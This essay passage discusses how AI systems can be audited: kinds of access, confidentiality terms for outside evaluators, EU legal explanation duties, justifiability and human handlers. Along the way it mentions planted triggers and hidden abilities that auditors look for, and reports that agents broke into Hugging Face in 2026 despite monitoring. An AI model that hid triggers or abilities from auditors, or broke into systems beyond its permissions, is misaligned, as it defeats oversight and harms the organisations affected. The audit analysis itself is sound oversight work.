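Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A language model can receive so many inputs that auditors have to guess which ones will cause trouble, and they are likely to miss rare failures or a planted trigger. With white-box access, they can calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for harmful inputs. They can also retrain the model slightly to see whether it has dangerous abilities it doesn't normally show.

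Auditors with only black-box access also cannot see which part of a system is responsible for its behaviour. If an assistant refuses to explain how to make a poison, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters to a company that plans to use the model without the filter.

The third argument is that developers who know what the tests will be can correct the system's outputs on those cases and leave the underlying flaw in place. A bank that expects an auditor to swap surnames, for example, could remove surnames from the applications while the model continues to penalise certain postcodes. An auditor with outside-the-box access could find the postcode problem by reading the list of inputs. More varied queries might also reveal it, so this is partly an argument for keeping the tests secret.

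*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, because documents alone don't show how the actual system behaves. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit, which is compatible with treating it as a minimum.

The Hugging Face investigators had extensive outside-the-box access but lacked even black-box access to the main model, which shows why an auditor may need several kinds of access.

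### Confidential access and public disclosure

A company can be audited without showing the public everything it shows the auditor. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors test a model without being able to copy its weights, having them work in secure rooms, and binding them by contract. These measures avoid most of the dangers of publishing weights or personal data. But the public then has to trust the auditor, and the audited company may control what the auditor can report.

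For METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the model and its raw reasoning traces under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post (METR, 2026). The Hugging Face investigators had somewhat better terms. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of their work, but they could state whether the redactions removed anything important to their conclusions. They said the redactions had not, except where they noted otherwise.

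In November 2026 OpenAI announced assessments by four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and versions of models saved during training. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and choose which staff Apollo may speak to, which falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI, but the restrictions it describes come from the published announcements.

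The rules on what an auditor can report matter as much as its access. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

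These terms still give OpenAI considerable control, but readers can at least learn that something is missing. Casper and colleagues likewise conclude that people can't interpret an audit properly unless they know what access the auditors had and what methods they used. The public therefore needs some information about the audit itself, but not necessarily about the model's weights or training data.

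### What the law requires

European law divides information among the three groups in a similar way. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants, to log events automatically while they run. Suppliers and the organisations that use the systems, which the Act calls deployers, must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Suppliers must also give deployers instructions covering a system's accuracy, its known risks and how to interpret its output.

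A person seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Regulators can demand much more, including training data and, if other checks prove insufficient, source code, but they must keep this material confidential. The Act also requires a public summary of training content for general-purpose models.

The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The right to an explanation covers only the first group, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

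People already have a related right under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In case C-203/22, which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but telling the customer how different personal data would have changed the result could. A company can work this out by rerunning the decision with altered data. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

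A company could therefore publish its whole algorithm and still fail to give a customer the explanation that the law requires. The Court's treatment of trade secrets also implies that a company can meet this duty without full transparency.

Illinois's SB 315 deals with annual audits. A duty to undergo an audit requires a company to give an auditor access, without requiring it to publish everything the auditor sees.

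None of these measures requires full transparency or identical outputs. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently over time in accuracy, robustness and security, but a system that words its answers differently each day could still comply.

### Justifiable decisions

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu propose a different way to make opaque systems accountable. In *Justifiability and AI*, they argue that people can trust a model they can't explain as long as its decisions are justifiable. In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) call an algorithm justifiable if it can help people understand why its decision is correct. They argue justifiability gives people a better basis for contesting decisions than transparency does.

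There is a good case for telling a rejected loan applicant why she was turned down. If the bank says that her debts exceed its limit, she can check the figure, dispute the limit or pay off some of the debt.

Justifications are less useful to an auditor who is looking for discrimination. Suppose 100 applicants all have debts above the bank's limit, and the system refuses the 40 with foreign surnames and approves the rest. The bank can correctly justify every refusal. The wrong decisions are the 60 approvals, but nobody appeals against an approval, so the bank may never have to justify one. An auditor could find the pattern by comparing all 100 decisions, or by resubmitting the same applications with different surnames. Justifications would help only if the bank had to give them for approvals too.

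### Trained human handlers

*AI, Trust, and Teaming*, a July 2026 paper by Nathan Wood, focuses more on the people who work with the system. Wood suggests that people in medicine and warfare should begin by treating opaque AI systems somewhat like working dogs, with trained handlers in charge. A handler can't read the dog's mind but can learn through training what the dog does well and when to hold it back. It is also clear who was responsible if something goes wrong.

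Wood draws on research by the psychologists Malle and Ullman, who distinguish trust in performance from moral trust. A targeting system that reliably hits enemy vehicles might not account for civilians nearby. Another system might strike less often because its designers built in restraint. A handler has to know which kind of system it is, and its strike success rate won't show this.

Wood admits that the comparison with animals is imperfect. Unlike a dog, a model can be replaced overnight with a different one, which leaves the handler's experience out of date. Handlers would then need retraining after major updates. Scale is also a problem, because one person can watch a dog, but nobody could have supervised 1,200 agents as they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The proposal is most plausible for a doctor who uses the same diagnostic system every day and regularly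 finds out whether it was right.

### When the procedure is in order and the system isn't

An organisation can have trained handlers, complete logs and a clean annual audit, and still use an unreliable system. In June 2026 OpenAI had an isolated test environment, a monitoring tool and staff on call, and an auditor could have confirmed that all three were in place. The tool raised an alert and the staff investigated it, much as the procedure intended, but agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later.

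Auditors can reduce this risk by checking results as well as procedures. In a hospital, they could run the system on 500 scans from patients whose diagnoses were confirmed by later tests and count the tumours it missed. If it missed one in five, the hospital's excellent records would make the failures easier to investigate but would give patients no reason to rely on the system. This count has the usual limits of testing, but good records also help here by showing whether the hospital has started using the system on patients unlike those in the test.
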